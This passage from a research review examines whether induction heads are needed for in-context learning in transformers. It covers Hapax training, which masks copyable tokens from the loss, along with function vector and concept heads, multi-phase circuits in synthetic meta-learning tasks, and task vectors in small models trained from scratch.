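Another variant, Thresholded-Hapax, addresses near-repeats. "National" with a leading space and "National" without one are different tokens, so the basic rule does not match them, although copying one helps to predict the other. The stricter rule treats two tokens as equal if their input vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3, and these two score 0.84. It drops 52.5% of tokens.

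The detailed comparison uses one random seed. The researchers trained two more pairs of normal and Hapax models for 18,000 steps, using other seeds, different hardware and a different number format. They also trained one pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models on 52.4 billion tokens.

### Copying became weaker but did not disappear

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether the model predicted the 25th. At step 5,000, the normal model was right 93.7% of the time and the randomly masked control 93.5%, but the Hapax model only 13.3%. The drop therefore came from which tokens the loss left out, not how many.

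Some copying returned later in training. The Hapax model's accuracy on this test was a seventh of the normal model's at step 5,000 and about a third of it (66% lower) at the end of training. Near-repeats may have supplied part of the missing signal, since the stricter variant's accuracy ended 89% below the normal model's.

The Hapax model also did worse on extractive tasks, whose answers are in the query. Of the tasks with a statistically significant difference, it did better than the normal model on only one. The masking rule does not directly cover these tasks. In the prompt "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer "pen" has already occurred, but not after a colon, so the rule would keep it in the loss. Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss evidently weakened other kinds of copying.

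In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point. For most of these heads, the score rose suddenly and then declined. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 80%, and scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. The counts were similar with the extra seeds, at eight and nine heads in the normal models and one and two in the Hapax models.

Many of the remaining heads no longer copied. The researchers took the ten heads with the highest induction scores in each model and replaced their outputs with averages, one head at a time. Six of the ten heads in the Hapax model made the correct repetition less likely, compared with two in the normal model. The Hapax loss rewards heads that match earlier tokens and then suppress what followed them.

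Şahin and colleagues give a different reason why the attention pattern survived. Models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling words from several tokens, and later heads may respond to their output even without training. To test this, they took the output of layer 4 in the normal model at step 5,000, when the model had previous-token heads in that layer but no strong induction heads in that layer or earlier ones. They inserted this output into the same model at step 0, when all weights were random. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that scored highest after the change were also among the five strongest in the finished normal model.

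An increase to 0.122 is small, but it suggests that some heads lean towards induction before they have learned anything. This would fit the possibility that a head's initial weights, rather than its time as an induction head, make it suitable for the FV role.

An induction head may be a useful starting point for an FV head because of where it attends. Hapax made this attention pattern rarer and weaker but did not remove all the training pressure for it, so the surviving pattern also limits what the experiment can rule out.

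### Few-shot accuracy and label copying

The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks, 26 from Todd and colleagues and eight that translate single words into English, with five examples in each prompt. On standard prompts, the 1B Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Taken alone, these figures suggest that weakening induction made little difference to task inference.

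However, a model can get some of these answers by copying. In the person-instrument task, the model names the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. If they were equally common, a model that copied the label of a random example would be right 25% of the time. The normal 2.8B model scored 21.0%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, its accuracy fell to 2.4%, so most of its apparent ability came from copying labels.

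They repeated the evaluation for all 34 tasks with the correct answer excluded from the examples. At 1B, Hapax then averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The two models differed significantly on 28 tasks, and Hapax did better on 26 of them.

Label copying can also make few-shot learning appear to start earlier than task inference does. In the additional seeds, the normal models' token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, after the sharp rise that accompanies induction heads. But when the prompt excluded the correct answer, accuracy remained below 3% until step 3,000. Between those steps, a model could already repeat labels but could barely infer a task. This may explain part of the early gain that Yin and Steinhardt saw in Pythia, since their ten-example prompts were even more likely to contain the correct label.

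Excluding the correct label also biases the comparison, this time in favour of Hapax. Sentiment classification has two labels, so when the correct answer is "positive", every example must be labelled "negative". A model that avoids repeating the examples can then get the right answer without understanding the sentence. The 2.8B Hapax model scored 28.8% on standard sentiment prompts and 86.7% with the correct label excluded, while the normal model fell from 61.9% to 20.6%. The normal model's low score doesn't only reflect a failure to infer the task, because five examples labelled "negative" are reasonable evidence that the answer is always "negative".

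A breakdown of the 2.8B results makes it possible to separate these effects:

| Tasks | Normal, standard | Hapax, standard | Normal, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 25.1% | 30.0% | 23.2% | 34.8% |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 36.1% | 41.8% | 36.1% | 41.9% |
| Factual knowledge and sequences (11) | 21.4% | 24.9% | 16.5% | 28.3% |
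| Translation (8) | 9.6% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Passage classification (3) | 41.2% | 23.2% | 12.7% | 55.6% |
| All (34) | 23.0% | 25.2% | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The three classification tasks account for about a third of Hapax's lead when the answer is excluded. Hapax was also ahead in the two most informative groups, which are translation tasks and tasks on word forms, synonyms and antonyms. Excluding the answer changes almost nothing in these groups because the examples rarely contain it. On country capitals, Hapax led by 61.4% to 48.7% whether or not the answer was excluded.

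Normal training could lower few-shot accuracy in two ways that involve no direct competition between kinds of head, so the experiment does not show that induction heads interfere with task inference. First, the Hapax loss averages over fewer tokens, so all of the model's feedback comes from tokens that copying cannot predict, whereas in normal training some of it comes from repeated text. Second, the normal 1B model was prone to getting stuck in repetition, and a language model acting as judge rated 84% of its free continuations as not fluent.

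### Low scores, lost abilities and the stricter rule

Accuracy was low on some of the tasks most closely associated with function vectors. On antonyms, the 2.8B Hapax model scored 7.9% and the normal 2.8B model 2.3%. On synonyms, they scored 4.9% and 3.0%. When both models can hardly do a task, similar scores are weak evidence about whether copying is needed to learn it. Tasks that the models had partly learned provide better evidence. On the past tense, for example, Hapax scored 71.3% and the normal model 67.9%.

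Accuracy on standard prompts dropped substantially for a few tasks. For naming a person's occupation, it fell from 17.5% in the normal 2.8B model to 3.0% in the Hapax model. On prompts that excluded the answer, the two models scored 2.8% and 2.6%, so the drop on standard prompts was probably due to reduced label copying.

This does not explain every task on which Hapax did worse. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the 1B Hapax model capitalised whole words correctly 62.2% of the time and the normal model 79.1%, whether or not the researchers excluded the answer. At 2.8B, Hapax did better, with 81.3% against 72.8%. The reversal might be due to model size or to ordinary variation between training runs, which a detailed comparison on one seed cannot measure. The overall averages are more reliable than the result on any single task.

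The stricter rule produced worse results. On standard prompts, Thresholded-Hapax beat the normal model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, and with the answer excluded, on 16 of 26. Its accuracy on plurals was 23.9%, against 63.9% for the normal model. This could mean that abstractive tasks need the remaining copying that the stricter rule removes. But the rule also drops more than half the tokens from the loss, and since a singular and its plural often have similar vectors, it may remove much of what a model would need to learn plurals.

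The translation results support the second reading. Words with the same meaning in different languages usually fall below the similarity threshold, so the stricter rule keeps more of the relevant feedback. On translation from Spanish, Thresholded-Hapax scored 14.2% and the normal model 7.0%. Thresholded-Hapax also named 29.1% of capitals correctly, despite having almost no ability to repeat random tokens. A comparison with a model trained with a random 52.5% of tokens left out of the loss would show how much of the damage comes from having less feedback.

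### Task inference began at about the same time

Final accuracy cannot show whether induction speeds up task inference, since a slower model might catch up. In both additional seeds, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 for the Hapax and normal models, and then the two improved together. By then, only the normal models had gone through the abrupt induction transition.

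This is the strongest result against the idea that models must learn to copy first. If a sudden gain in copying enabled task inference, the Hapax models should have started inferring tasks later. The curves could still hide a short delay on particular tasks, because they average over 34 tasks and easy ones can dominate the early rise. The Hapax models also had some prefix-matching heads by step 3,000, so the result bears more on strong copying and the abrupt transition than on induction in every form.

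The Hapax result seems to conflict with ablations of finished models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that blocking the induction attention pattern in some heads hurt few-shot performance about as much as removing those heads entirely. Both results could hold if a normally trained model relies on induction because it has strong induction heads, while a model without them learns to do the same tasks another way.

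When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from the normal model, its accuracy fell close to zero. In the Hapax models, accuracy fell more gradually as they removed more of these heads. They conclude that Hapax training spreads in-context learning over more components.

### Function vector heads and concept heads still form

Şahin and colleagues used the same kind of causal test as Todd and colleagues and found that the Hapax model does develop FV heads. These heads mattered more for abstractive tasks than heads with high induction scores did, as in the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

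Only one head in the main Hapax model ever had an induction score above 80%, so if the model has several FV heads, at most one of them could have first been an induction head of that strength. The others could still have started as weaker induction heads. Plotting each final FV head's induction score over training, as Yin and Steinhardt did for Pythia, would show whether they did.

The paper does not say when the FV heads formed, which is a serious gap because they might take longer to develop without induction even if few-shot accuracy rises on time. Yin and Steinhardt dated FV heads in Pythia to around step 16,000, and the 1B Hapax run ended at step 19,900, which leaves little room for a long delay if Pythia's date applies here. But Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for their FV score, and that score can lag behind the head's actual function. Şahin and colleagues saved checkpoints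 every 100 steps, so they could measure the timing directly.

The accuracy curves show that both Hapax and normal models began to infer tasks soon after step 3,000, long before FV heads emerge in Pythia. Either FV heads have some effect well before their scores stand out, or other components handle the first abstractive tasks.

The researchers also looked for concept heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its individual tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified these with words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their prompt contains random tokens followed by such a word, then repeats the random tokens and the word's first token. They take a head's output at the last random token before the repeated word, and insert it into a second prompt whose first half contains unrelated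 tokens. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead:

$$S_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[\,P(c_2 \mid \text{head's output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unchanged})\,\right]$$

Here $C$ is the set of words and $c_2$ is the second token of each. A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but would probably have little effect on "ax". A high score therefore suggests that the head carries the whole word.

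Feucht and colleagues found that these heads tend to attend to the end of the word, where earlier layers have assembled its meaning. Removing them from Llama 2 7B damaged its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on copying nonsense. Removing the heads that copy single tokens damaged nonsense copying and left the other tasks mostly intact. With enough token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

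Concept heads develop similarly to FV heads. In OLMo 2 7B, some of the strongest concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The Hapax model's concept-head scores were still close to the normal model's, so a head does not seem to need to learn to copy tokens well to become a concept head. Because Hapax follows Pythia's design and data, the experiment cannot show whether OLMo's concept heads depended on their earlier copying.

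### Token-loss difference without copying

The experiment also explains why token-loss difference can jump when task inference has barely begun. Although Olsson and colleagues chose this measure to be independent of any set of tasks, it does depend on how much of a text repeats. If $q_t$ is the share of tokens at position $t$ that copying could predict, $C_t$ the average loss on those tokens and $N_t$ the average loss on the others, then

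$$L_t = (1 - q_t)\,N_t + q_t\,C_t$$

and the token-loss difference is $L_{50} - L_{500}$. By the 500th token, more pairs have had a chance to occur before, so $q_{500}$ is larger than $q_{50}$. Anything that changes the loss on repeated tokens therefore changes $L_{500}$ more than $L_{50}$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500. For both a normal model and a Hapax model, the loss on all other tokens is 3.0 at position 50 and 2.9 at position 500. If the normal model has a loss of 1.5 on the tokens that copying can predict, its token-loss difference is 2.85 − 2.48 = 0.37. If the Hapax model has a loss of 5.0 on those tokens, its difference is 3.20 − 3.53 = −0.33. By this measure, the Hapax model gets worse with more context, even though both models predict the other tokens equally well.

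The measured curves roughly followed this pattern. In the additional seeds, the normal models reached a token-loss difference of 0.45 at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42, close to the plateau that Olsson and colleagues reported. The Hapax models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became steadily more negative, even as their accuracy on abstractive tasks improved.

The researchers then recomputed the measure on texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden jump disappeared from the normal model's curve, and both models improved gradually. The revised paper finds no statistically significant difference between them. Hapax had lower losses at both positions, which is unsurprising, since it was trained only on tokens like these.

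The abrupt change reported in 2022 was therefore mostly a gain in predicting repeated text. But the restricted measure does not test task inference, because knowing a document's subject makes later words easier to predict even if the model cannot work out a rule from examples.

### Why other ways of blocking induction failed

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent induction more directly. One method added the average induction score of all heads to the loss as a penalty:

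$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = \frac{\lambda}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. When they computed the penalty on random repeated sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences and kept copying in ordinary text.

Computing it on the training text lowered the induction scores, but the model could still repeat random tokens. Its heads had learned to attend one position further along. In a text of the form A B C … A, a head can get B from the position of C if a previous-token head has recorded there that B came before. The model could thus copy without the attention pattern that defines an induction head. Because a low induction score doesn't rule out copying, the accuracy on repeated sequences is an essential part of the evidence that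 Hapax worked.

The other method, similar to one Yin and Steinhardt had proposed, was to reset heads to random weights whenever their induction score exceeded 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, resetting the weights produced about three times as many induction heads as normal training. When the researchers also reset the optimizer's stored information about those heads, training stalled and every head's induction score went up.

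These methods failed because copying still reduced the loss on the training text, so the model found another way to copy or learned to copy again. Hapax leaves copying out of the loss, but this also encourages the model to avoid repetition.

### Making induction appear earlier, later or not at all

Hapax compares strong copying with weak copying. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) instead varies the reward for copying in steps, using a much smaller model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads, and no MLPs.

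Wang and Murfet estimated how sensitive each head was to each training token, by calculating how the head's contribution to the loss would respond if that token had slightly more weight. A principal component analysis of these sensitivities gave every token a position $z$ on an axis associated with the induction circuit. Tokens that complete a repeated pattern had strongly negative values. The researchers then trained new models in which each token's loss had the weight

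$$w(z) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } z \le -2 \\ 1 + (1-a)\,z/2 & \text{if } -2 < z < 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

With $a = 4$, a strongly repetitive token counted four times, and a token at $z = -1$ counted 2.5 times. They trained four models for each of $a = 0$, 1, 2 and 4.

Setting $a$ to 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Values of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and reach higher induction scores. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, while those with $a = 4$ often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so in this small model the reweighting affected both halves of the circuit. The larger Hapax model may have kept some prefix matching because its previous-token heads also served other purposes.

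The method targets induction imperfectly. The axis reflects a balance between induction and other processes, such as predicting word endings. Suppressing induction also changed how the model responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

Wang and Murfet did not test task inference, and such a small model would be poorly suited to it. But their method could test whether copying helps a model learn to infer tasks, which Hapax leaves open. If it does, raising the weight of repeated tokens in a larger model should make few-shot accuracy rise earlier on prompts that exclude the answer.

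In a related intervention on language models, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) replaces a small share of the natural training text with synthetic passages that reward copying, keeps total compute the same, and evaluates few-shot performance. However, "earlier" induction in this paper means induction in earlier layers at a fixed checkpoint, so the design does not test whether models that learn to copy after fewer training steps also learn to infer tasks sooner.

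## A small transformer that must infer the task

Hapax weakened copying in a language model but did not remove it. Researchers can design a synthetic task so that copying does not give the answer. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such a task and tracked which attention patterns appeared as accuracy rose to 100%.

### From copying a label to choosing a task

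The task is adapted from a copying task that Reddy (2024) used in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* to study how induction heads form. In Reddy's task, a model reads several inputs, each followed by a label, and then a query input from the same class as one of the earlier inputs. The inputs are vectors instead of words. Each class has a random central vector, and each input is its class's vector plus some noise. The model can label the query either by finding the matching input and copying its label or by memorising the label of every class.

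Minegishi and colleagues blocked both solutions. They created several tasks, each of which pairs classes with labels in its own random way, and drew all the examples in a sequence from one of them. If $f(x)$ is the label of input $x$ under that task, the model reads the sequence on the left and must give the label on the right:

$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ \dots,\ x_N,\ f(x_N),\ x_q \;\rightarrow\; f(x_q)$$

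The standard version has three tasks, 64 classes, 32 labels and four examples. No example input matches the query $x_q$, so the model cannot copy the label. Memorisation alone leaves up to three candidate labels for each query. To do better, the model has to memorise all the tasks and use the examples to work out which one applies. Similarly, a model that has already memorised countries' capitals needs a few examples only to work out that it should name the capital. The setup does not test whether a model can learn a new task from its prompt.

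The main model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that predicts a label. When trained on a single task with the query's class always among the examples, the same model formed an induction head, and its accuracy rose in one jump.

### A miniature version

A version with two tasks, three inputs and one example per sequence is small enough to work through by hand:

| Input | Label in task 1 | Label in task 2 |
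|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the query is "a". The example before it can be "b 2" or "c 3" from task 1, or "b 3" or "c 1" from task 2. Copying the example's label gives the wrong answer in all four cases.

A model that ignores the example can only narrow the answer to 1 or 2, so it is right half the time. A model that uses the example's label but not its input is right 75% of the time. No two inputs share a label within a task, so if the example's label is 2, the answer for "a" must be 1, and if the label is 1, the answer must be 2. That settles two of the four possible cases. In the other two, the label is 3, which fits either task, so the model is right half the time. A model that uses the whole pair can also distinguish "c 3" from "b 3", so it is always right.

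### Three circuits, in training order

With three tasks, Minegishi and colleagues' models went through these strategies in the same order, and accuracy plateaued after each of the first two. The researchers defined three measures of attention to see what had changed inside the models. Here, $p_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Inputs are at odd positions, each followed by its label at the next even position, and the query is at position $2N+1$.

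| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | $p_{2N+1,\,2N+1}$ | the query's attention to itself |
| Label attention | $\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{2N+1,\,2k}$ | the query's total attention to the labels |
| Chunk example | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{2k,\,2k-1}$ | each label's average attention to its own input |

Computing these measures separately for each layer distinguishes the circuits:

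| Circuit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Accuracy with three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | bigram | bigram | 30–40% |
| Semi-context | label attention | bigram | about 75% |
| Full-context | chunk example | label attention | 100% |

In the *non-context circuit*, the query attends to itself in both layers, so the model answers using only its weights. The weights store the query's label under each task but not which task applies, which limits accuracy to about one third.

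In the *semi-context circuit*, the query attends to the labels in the first layer. Each label's vector holds only the label at that point, because no earlier layer has written the input into it, so the query gets the labels but not which inputs they belonged to. In the second layer, the query attends to itself again, and the model combines the labels with what it has memorised.

In the *full-context circuit*, each label first attends to its own input, so its position holds both the input and the label. In the second layer, the query attends to these positions and collects the input-label pairs. The MLP then has enough information to identify the task and use it to label the query.

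The measures changed at the same training steps where accuracy jumped. To check that the circuits caused the plateaus, the researchers trained models that could use only one circuit's attention patterns, and each model levelled off at the accuracy of that circuit's phase. The model given the full-context patterns from the start went straight to 100%, so neither of the earlier circuits has to come first for the rest of the model to learn the task. However, the earlier circuits might still help a model discover where to attend, which this model did not have to do.

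### Why labels alone are informative

Minegishi and colleagues derived the accuracy of the semi-context circuit for a simplified case with two tasks, as many labels as classes ($K$ of each), four examples from different classes, and no pair common to both tasks. As in the miniature, the model can rule out the wrong candidate whenever it appears among the examples. The probability of this is

$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-2}{4}}{\binom{K-1}{4}} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

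and the accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2$. That comes to 79% with 8 classes, 63% with 16 and 56% with 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predictions almost exactly.

The formula does not explain the 75% plateau in the main experiment. With 64 classes it would give only 53%, for two tasks instead of three. The plateau is probably higher because the main experiment has half as many labels as classes. If each class were labeled independently at random, about 13% of the labels would go unused in any one task, and seeing such a label would rule that task out. Other labels would be common in one task and rare in another. By a rough calculation, a model that made the best use of these differences could identify the task from four labels 70% to 80% of the time.

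The semi-context circuit ignores which label belongs to which input, so shuffling the labels among a prompt's examples should not affect it. The researchers tested this and found that accuracy on shuffled prompts rose when the circuit formed. They propose that similar circuits explain why language models sometimes do nearly as well when the examples have random labels. This could be part of the explanation, but correct labels matter more to language models' performance than that result suggests. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which corrupted pairs lowered accuracy, and *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that randomised labels lower the probabilities that models assign to the correct answers.

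A label-only stage would also affect when FV heads appear. The FV test inserts a head's normal output into the model's run on a prompt with shuffled labels. A head that identifies the task from the labels alone would produce much the same output for both prompts, so the insertion would change little. Such a head could raise few-shot accuracy and still have an FV score near zero. Nobody has looked for a label-only stage in Pythia, but if language models go through one, it could contribute to the gap there between the first gains in few-shot accuracy and the rise in FV scores.

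### How tasks and data change the stages

The first plateau has a height of about $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. The model improved in a single jump when trained on one task and went through the three phases when trained on two or more. Models trained on up to 18 tasks still improved in sudden jumps, but the jumps came later.

Other properties of the data can remove a phase altogether:

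- **Classes.** With 32 classes, the models tended to skip the non-context phase. With 128 or 256, they went from the non-context circuit directly to the full-context one. The labels say less about the task when there are more classes, so the semi-context circuit offers little improvement.
- **Noise.** More variation within each class removed the semi-context phase, and the highest level removed the non-context phase as well. Both circuits rely on memorised pairs, which noise makes harder to learn.
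- **Unequal frequencies.** When some classes were much more common than others, the models tended to skip one of the early phases. When some tasks were more common, the models memorised the most frequent task first and learned the others with the full-context circuit directly. The average accuracy over all tasks barely showed this.
- **Examples.** The phases were visible with up to about eight examples per sequence. With 16 or more, accuracy rose to 100% in one step.

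The sequence of circuits therefore depends on the training data, and a model can learn the full-context circuit without first learning the others. Natural text has many of the features that removed a phase here, such as very unequal frequencies and long contexts.

### Several heads and a smooth curve

A model with one head per layer has to give up one attention pattern to adopt the next, but a second head in each layer lets it keep both. In the two-head model, one head in each layer kept attending to the query, as in the non-context circuit, while the other developed the full-context patterns. Accuracy rose smoothly, without plateaus.

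The second head nevertheless went through a distinct intermediate stage. Around step 30,000, it showed the semi-context pattern of high label attention in the first layer and a high bigram score in the second. Accuracy depends on the combined output of all heads, so one head can change what it does without a visible jump in accuracy. Models with four or five layers also improved smoothly and, like the two-layer models, formed the full-context circuit in their first two layers.

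Individual heads in Pythia could therefore change abruptly even though few-shot accuracy and FV scores rise gradually. Yin and Steinhardt could easily have missed such changes because they examined few checkpoints.

### What the final circuit shares with induction

In the first layer of both the full-context circuit and the induction circuit, each label attends to the input before it. In the second layer of the induction circuit, an induction head retrieves the label whose input matches the query. The full-context circuit has no matching input to find, so its second layer collects information from many input-label pairs, and the answer comes from the model's weights.

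*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* finds the same division of labour in another synthetic task. Each sequence comes from one of a fixed set of Markov chains (tables of probabilities for moving from one state to the next), and the model must predict the next state. In both of the circuits that use pairs of neighbouring states, the first layer attends to the previous state. The second layer then does induction in one circuit, while in the other it has a "task recognition head" that averages over all the pairs. Replacing this average with one from another chain's sequence made the model predict states for that other chain.

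Whether induction heads formed before task recognition depended on the number of chains in the training set. With fewer than about 94 chains, task recognition developed without induction heads forming first. With more chains, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000, induction came first and task recognition eventually replaced it. When a model copies before it infers tasks, the cause may therefore be the variety of its training data rather than a need for induction heads to form first.

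The study also finds that averaging the pairs loses which member went with which, unless the model first combines the two members of each pair nonlinearly. The main model of Minegishi and colleagues has no MLP between its attention layers, so if its second layer gave all pairs equal weight, it would pass on which inputs and labels had occurred but not how they were paired. That would usually be enough to identify the task, since two tasks rarely give the same four inputs the same four labels in any order. Unequal attention can occur and would preserve some of the pairing, but the attention pattern alone does not show that the model uses it.

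### Looking for the same structure in language models

To see whether the final circuit exists in a language model, Minegishi and colleagues gave the 48-layer GPT2-XL 872 film-review prompts, each with two labelled examples. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the end of the prompt attended to the labels mostly in middle and later layers. In slides about the work, *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi concludes that the three circuits also appear in GPT2-XL. This goes further than the measurements support, because they cover only a finished model and average over all the heads in each layer, and an induction circuit that copies "Positive" or "Negative" from an example would produce a similar pattern.

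Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, provide causal evidence from Google's open model Gemma-2 2B. They blocked the flow of information between chosen positions in a prompt by substituting activations from prompts made of random words. In one test, they left open only the routes from each example's input to its output, from the outputs to the final position, and from the query to the final position. These are essentially the routes used by the full-context circuit. The model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three of five tasks. It kept less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals, which also needed connections between one example and the next. The strongest FV heads mostly carried information from the example outputs to the final position, which corresponds to the second layer of the small model.

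In language models, the first step is less clearly shared with induction than it is in the small transformer. In the synthetic sequences, each label comes directly after its input, so joining a pair and attending to the previous token are the same operation. In "France → Paris", however, the token before "Paris" is the arrow. Bakalova and colleagues found that information in Gemma-2 can move directly from the inputs to the outputs without passing through the separator, so the heads that move it need not be the previous-token heads that induction uses. The ablations in the Hapax study showed that previous-token heads do matter for few-shot accuracy, but this may be only because they help assemble words.

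### A shared part without a copying stage

Minegishi and colleagues infer from the shared first layer that even a simple copying task contributes to the ability to infer tasks. A model that had learned to copy would already have one of the two parts. But they did not test whether a model trained on copying first learns task inference sooner.

In their main experiment, task inference instead developed where copying did not help, and no induction phase came before the full-context circuit. The semi-context circuit reads labels from the prompt but uses them to choose among memorised answers. The order can even be reversed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a strategy based on context labels and memorised pairs replaced induction late in training and reused induction's second-layer heads.

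The shared part suggests another explanation for the order seen in language models. Once a model can join neighbouring tokens, it can learn both copying and task inference, and copying may appear first because it needs only a match, not a set of memorised tasks. Induction heads and FV heads would then depend on the same earlier heads, but not on each other.

Natural text rewards both abilities, but the main experiment does not. Minegishi and colleagues came closer in a variation where the query's class sometimes appeared among the examples, so that copying worked for some sequences. As the share of these sequences grew, accuracy rose more smoothly and the phases became harder to see. They report accuracy for these runs but not the attention measures. Measuring the query's attention to the one matching label and to all the labels would show whether a model that can use both methods learns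 to copy first, and whether the same second-layer head then switches to the other method.

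## When task vectors form in small transformers trained from scratch

The small models of Minegishi and colleagues could not copy their answers from the prompt, but they chose among a few tasks stored in their weights. In regression on random numbers, by contrast, each prompt defines a new function. Inputs practically never repeat, and the prompt almost certainly does not contain the answer. If a task vector still forms, learning to copy tokens can't be a necessary step towards one, at least in models this small.

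### Regression from examples in the prompt

In in-context linear regression, every prompt has its own hidden list of weights $\mathbf{w}$. The model reads several inputs $\mathbf{x}_i$, each followed by its output $y_i = \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}_i$, and must give the output for a new input. Suppose the inputs are pairs and the weights are (2, −1). The examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 determine both weights, so the answer for (3, 2) is 6 − 2 = 4. With $d$ numbers per input, $d$ linearly independent examples are enough to determine the weights when the outputs contain no noise.

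In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a three-layer GPT-2-style transformer learned this task with six numbers per input. It was trained on 76.8 million random prompts with up to 63 examples each. The task's hidden weights came in six groups, each varying around a centre where one weight is 1 and the other five are 0.

To run the insertion test of Hendel and colleagues, the researchers began each prompt with an uninformative placeholder token. They saved the activation at an example's output, then inserted it in the same layer at the placeholder of a prompt that contained only the placeholder and a new input. They used 50 demonstration prompts for each function and kept the layer that gave the lowest error.

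With an inserted vector computed from 50 demonstration prompts, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for predictions made without information about the function. The model did somewhat better with the full set of examples in the prompt than with the vector. A vector computed from only one demonstration prompt was no better than chance, so the encoding was noisy.

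The result is easier to achieve than it looks because the weights are grouped. If each weight varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 1/4, the best fixed guess has an error of about 1.2. (The paper gives 1/4 as the variance, which would put this baseline near 2.3.) A vector that conveyed only the group would leave an error of 6 × (1/4)², or about 0.38. The observed error of 0.25 is lower, so the vector seems to carry some information about the exact weights, but most of the improvement could come from telling the six groups apart.

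### Depth, context length and prompt format

A model can solve the regression task without forming a usable task vector. When the researchers trained models with three to eight layers on inputs of four to nine numbers, the vectors were clearest with three to five layers and at most seven numbers. For inputs of six numbers, inserting an activation from any single layer of a five- or six-layer model gave nearly random predictions. The deeper models still predicted well from examples. The researchers suggest that such models can approximate the least-squares solution in one pass, without first storing the function in one place.

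The vectors were also clearest just before extra examples in the prompt stopped lowering the error, which in some models was around the fourth example. After that, the inserted activation became less useful, presumably because information about the function had spread over more positions. The model's own predictions did not get worse.

Where a vector forms depends on the task. The second of three layers was the best source for linear regression, and the third of six for a variant in which the output is the sine of $\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}$. A third task used whole numbers from 0 to 999 as tokens and one of nine functions of the form

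$$f(x) = (a x + b) \bmod 1000, \qquad a \in \{1,2,3\},\; b \in \{0,1,2\}$$

For this task, the fifth of six layers was usually best. Wider models formed clearer task vectors on the whole-number task but weaker ones on the regression tasks, perhaps because they had more room for a direct solution.

Prompt format had the largest effect on whether task vectors formed. They formed when each output came directly after its input. When an arrow token separated the two, as in the prompts that Hendel and colleagues gave to pretrained language models, the researchers found no task vectors with any of four extraction methods. The activations at the arrow were nearly the same for different functions. In a pretrained model, by contrast, the task vector is at the arrow. The researchers' explanation is that a language model has learned from text what an arrow means and can use it to summarise the examples,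 while in a model trained from scratch the arrow is only a pause at a fixed position.

So a failed insertion shows only that no single activation contains the task in a form the model can reuse. The model may still infer the task in a more distributed way, and Pythia could be doing the same before its FV scores rise.

### A training loss that puts the vector in a chosen place

Since ordinary training left the task vectors weak, the researchers added the insertion test itself to the training objective. They call the extra term the task vector prompting loss. If $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and a further input $\mathbf{x}_{i+1}$, $h_i^{l}$ is the activation at the $i$-th output in layer $l$, and $z$ is the placeholder, the model minimises

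$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\,\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(\mathbf{x}_{i+1})\big) \;+\; \ell\big(M([z, \mathbf{x}_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{l}),\, f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is the error. The first term is ordinary in-context learning. In the second, the model receives only the placeholder and a test input, with $h_i^{l}$ inserted at the placeholder. The researchers choose $l$ before training, so they don't need to search for the vector afterwards.

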